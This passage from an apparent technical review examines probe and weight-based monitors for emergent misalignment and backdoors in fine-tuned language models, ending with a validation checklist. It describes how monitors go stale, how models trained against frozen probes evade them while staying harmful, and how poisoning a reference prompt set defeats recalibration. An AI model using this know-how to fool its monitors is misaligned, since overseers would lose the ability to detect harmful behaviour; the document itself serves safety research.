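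A direction that fails the ablation check can still be a good detector. The model may even use that direction, because later layers can rebuild what ablation removes. But a refusal probe that actually detects formality will stop working once a fine-tune teaches the model to refuse informally. A failed check is therefore a reason to test the monitor on more varied fine-tunes before relying on it.

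### Tracking seven traits during training

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor for checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. They used four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they estimated a difference-of-means direction in each model for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Every ten training steps they ran the model on the same 115 neutral prompts and averaged its activations at the last token of the prompt. With $\bar{h}^{(k)}$ the average at checkpoint $k$ and $d_t$ the direction for trait $t$, the monitor's inputs are the seven numbers

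$$\frac{(\bar{h}^{(k)} - \bar{h}^{(0)}) \cdot d_t}{\|\bar{h}^{(0)}\|}.$$

For each model, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) learned to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these numbers. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the forests on 48 LoRA runs with four datasets and tested them on 36 runs with three others. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The AUC was 0.989, and the monitors missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. Simpler monitors did worse:

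| What the monitor measures | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along one "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Length of the drift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of the LoRA update in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Total size of the LoRA update | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The choice of traits also matters. Seven directions for properties such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

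Like Paul's adapters, these LoRA runs changed only query and value matrices, so their updates wrote nothing directly along any trait direction. Every checkpoint processed the same prompts, so new text can't explain the result either. This is strong evidence that a monitor can work well on fine-tunes whose updates don't write directly along its directions.

A high cosine sometimes didn't distinguish harmful training from harmless training. In the Llama and Gemma models, harmless maths training and bad medical advice moved the seven numbers in almost the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.98 to the main axis of drift in both cases, and differed only in how far they moved them. Distance isn't sufficient either, since two Llama runs had moved equally far along that axis when one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other gave 29.2%.

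The low false-alarm rate is less impressive than it looks because all 12 test runs that stayed safe used a dataset of number sequences, which was meant to cause misalignment but barely moved the models. In a harder test with a fourth dataset, Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. In Llama, the harmless training produced 72% as much drift as the dangerous training. The monitors still flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones.

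The monitors did worse under other changes. With full fine-tuning, they still ranked checkpoints well (AUC 0.92 to 0.93) but missed about 22% of dangerous ones at the old threshold. Drift levelled off within 10 steps under full fine-tuning, compared with about 60 under LoRA, so a given score no longer indicated the same risk. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, a random forest calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint. Recalibrating it on the larger model's own runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. For much longer runs, simpler features combined with the training step worked better than the seven directions.

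When the starting model was already misaligned, the monitor failed and recalibration didn't fix it. One likely reason is that the monitor measures change from the starting model, so it doesn't detect traits that model already had.

Calibration also needs examples of dangerous training. Monitors calibrated without the harmful-advice datasets missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints, and those calibrated without the extreme sports data as well missed 68%. The monitor rarely gives advance warning. In the 24 dangerous test runs, the first alarm came before the model crossed the 6% line in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four.

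Nghiem and colleagues say that their monitor detects the onset of emergent misalignment but doesn't identify its causal mechanism. They also warn against reading the seven numbers as separate measures of seven traits. The traits that mattered most differed from model to model. Without a known mechanism, users have little basis for predicting which new training methods will make the monitor fail, so they have to find out by testing.

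### When a fixed probe goes stale

A probe trained before fine-tuning doesn't always work as well afterward. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models and tested them again, without retraining them, after 12 kinds of update to the models. LoRA reduced a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in 43% of cases, compared with 1.9% for storing weights at lower precision. Across all updates, drops this large occurred in 57% of cases for personal information probes and 8% for refusal probes. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost AUC, so the information was usually still in the activations, but the old direction no longer matched it.

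A probe can also keep its AUC when its old threshold stops working, because AUC depends only on how the scores are ranked. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with an updated version. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet no AUC changed by more than 0.0058.

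If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution and keep their spread, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations is enough to cause an increase that large. A large enough drift can produce this shift even if its cosine with the probe is near zero.

Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target on average. This requires no new labels, but it can't restore a probe's ability to separate harmful from harmless prompts if fine-tuning has weakened it. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that after harmful fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, a new threshold raised a frozen probe's balanced accuracy from 0.602 to only 0.713, where 0.5 is chance.

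When a probe separates classes less well after fine-tuning, Duan fits a map between the old and new models' activations on unlabelled text. This repaired all 111 stale cases in the test, where a repair meant recovering at least half of the lost AUC. Shire and Kim found that such maps preserve the ranking but can leave the false-alarm rate far from its target, so the threshold needs resetting afterwards.

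Developers can also update the probe as the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes three regimes: freezing the probe, updating it continuously from its current weights, and training a new one from scratch after each change to the model. The experiments rewarded models for lowering the probe's score, which is a much harsher test than ordinary fine-tuning. Models trained against frozen probes learned to evade the probe completely but remained harmful. Models trained against continuously updated probes also became less harmful. New linear probes could still detect harmful text after training, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 before.

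A low score from a frozen probe is weak evidence that the trait is absent if training used that probe as a target. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reward evading the probe, so any mismatch between the frozen probe and the updated model should be less systematic. Refitting the probe also has drawbacks. A probe refitted on a fixed set of labelled texts can show that the model still represents harmfulness, but not that it behaves harmfully. Separately fitted probes may also score on different scales, so a rise between checkpoints may only reflect the refit.

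Some evidence indicates that trait directions are more stable than this suggests. Aneja, Mittal and colleagues found in *Intrinsic Guardrails* that the geometry of personality traits stays highly stable between aligned models and their misaligned fine-tunes. Vectors from an instruction-tuned model could regulate misalignment in the fine-tunes without adjustment.

Both findings can be true. If fine-tuning shifts all activations by the same vector, every difference of means stays the same, and so do the angles between trait directions. But every probe score changes unless the shift is perpendicular to the probe. Steering also works quite well when the direction is somewhat wrong, as Gröger and colleagues showed with rotated shifts, whereas a threshold set for 1% false alarms can fail after a small shift.

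Aneja and colleagues also found that ablating the "evil" persona vector raised misalignment above 40%. Perhaps the models also use this direction to detect what they should avoid. A direction's name is therefore not enough to tell which changes along it are dangerous.

### Monitors built from the weight update

All of these monitors require someone to choose a trait first. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) instead take their directions from the update. In each layer, they use the 20 leading left singular vectors of the change to the attention output matrix and the same number for the MLP output matrix. They run ordinary traffic through the fine-tuned model and record the highest and lowest cosine between each vector and any token's activation. The monitor flags any later input that produces a cosine outside that vector's range, then widens the range to include it.

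If the inputs come in random order, the $n$th has at most a $2/n$ chance of setting a new extreme along any one vector. With $t$ vectors, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 vectors, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% takes about 256,000 inputs, though the actual rate can fall below 1% with fewer.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests. It flagged 93% to 100% of triggered answers in eight of nine setups and 67% in the other, with a false alarm rate below 1%. It also flagged 36% to 95% of answers on topics that three models had been trained to forget. Neither test required specifying in advance what to look for.

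The vectors don't come with labels, however, so Zhong and Raghunathan had a language model summarise the ten transcripts at each end of each vector's range. In a Qwen model, 26 of the summaries mentioned emojis, and the model did use emojis in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, more than the two other models tested. But because a summary can only describe what is in the transcripts, a vector for malice would get a misleading label, or none, if nothing in the traffic brought the malice out.

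The traffic must therefore include the behaviour when the method is used for naming, but should exclude it when the method is used for flagging, because anything in the calibration traffic becomes part of the normal range. Zhong and Raghunathan think this explains the 67%, since that model's trigger words were common in ordinary traffic.

The method would probably also miss a trait that is always active, such as those that Gröger and colleagues largely preserved with one constant vector per matrix. Adding a constant vector shifts the activations for every input, including the inputs that set the normal range, so no input stands out. If a fine-tune changes only the query and value matrices, as in the experiments of Nghiem and colleagues, the updates to the output matrices are zero and provide no vectors.

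### Do weight and activation monitors have separate blind spots?

Paul argues that they probably do, because the directions found in weights and activations are nearly perpendicular. Even if that comparison used the right spaces, the conclusion wouldn't follow. In the two-layer example, suppose the update adds $a\,u$ to the stream, which raises the probe's score by $1.5a$. A weight monitor that measures $a$ and a probe on $p$ then give proportional signals, although $u$ and $p$ are perpendicular. Both could miss a fine-tune with a small $a$.

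If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous fine-tunes, both miss 1% when their errors are independent and 10% when they miss the same ones. Showing with 95% confidence that both miss fewer than 1% would take about 300 dangerous fine-tunes, with at least one monitor catching each one, whereas Paul had eight adapters trained on inverted harmlessness preferences.

A better reason to expect some differences is that the two monitors examine different matrices and inputs. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor cannot detect adapters that change only queries and values, which are the kind Nghiem and colleagues used to calibrate theirs. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor might miss a backdoor that has no effect on its 115 neutral prompts, while Zhong and Raghunathan's could detect it when someone uses the trigger. Neither difference could be inferred from a cosine.

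### Validating a monitor after fine-tuning

A developer who wants to keep using a monitor on a fine-tuned model could proceed as follows.

1. Label the model's behaviour. Sample answers from several training runs, including some dangerous ones, and have a judge rate them. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so compute intervals over runs. Check the judge as well: for Paul's adapters that produced only incoherent text, Llama Guard, a safety classifier, called 99.4% of answers unsafe, while GPT-4o found none of 300 harmful. The labels should cover each kind of harm separately. In Shire and Kim's tests, an attacker who controlled the update could weaken detection of one kind of harm without triggering either of two label-free checks, but labelled harmful prompts revealed it.

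2. Compare scores on the same text. Run the parent and the fine-tuned model on identical prompts, and then on both sets of answers. If the score rises only on the new answers, and by as much in the parent, the monitor is detecting the words. It may still be useful, but a classifier that reads the output might do just as well.

3. Train benign controls. Use the same recipe and prompts with harmless answers, as in the extreme sports experiment. The monitor should separate the dangerous fine-tunes from these controls, not just from the parent.

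4. Recalibrate, then test on new data. Reset the threshold on harmless prompts and measure false alarms on others. With 1,000 test prompts and a true rate of 1%, the measured rate will usually be between 0.4% and 1.6%. Next, measure detection on labelled harmful examples. If the ranking has deteriorated, realign or refit the probe and set the threshold again. Protect the stored prompts, too. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of a 1,000-prompt reference set with high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts, because the planted ones filled the top 1% of scores that determines the threshold.

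5. Test interventions on the fine-tuned model itself, not just on the parent, if the direction will also be used for steering. Include random directions as controls and check that the answers remain coherent.

6. Repeat the validation when the base model, the training method, the length of training or the starting model's alignment changes.
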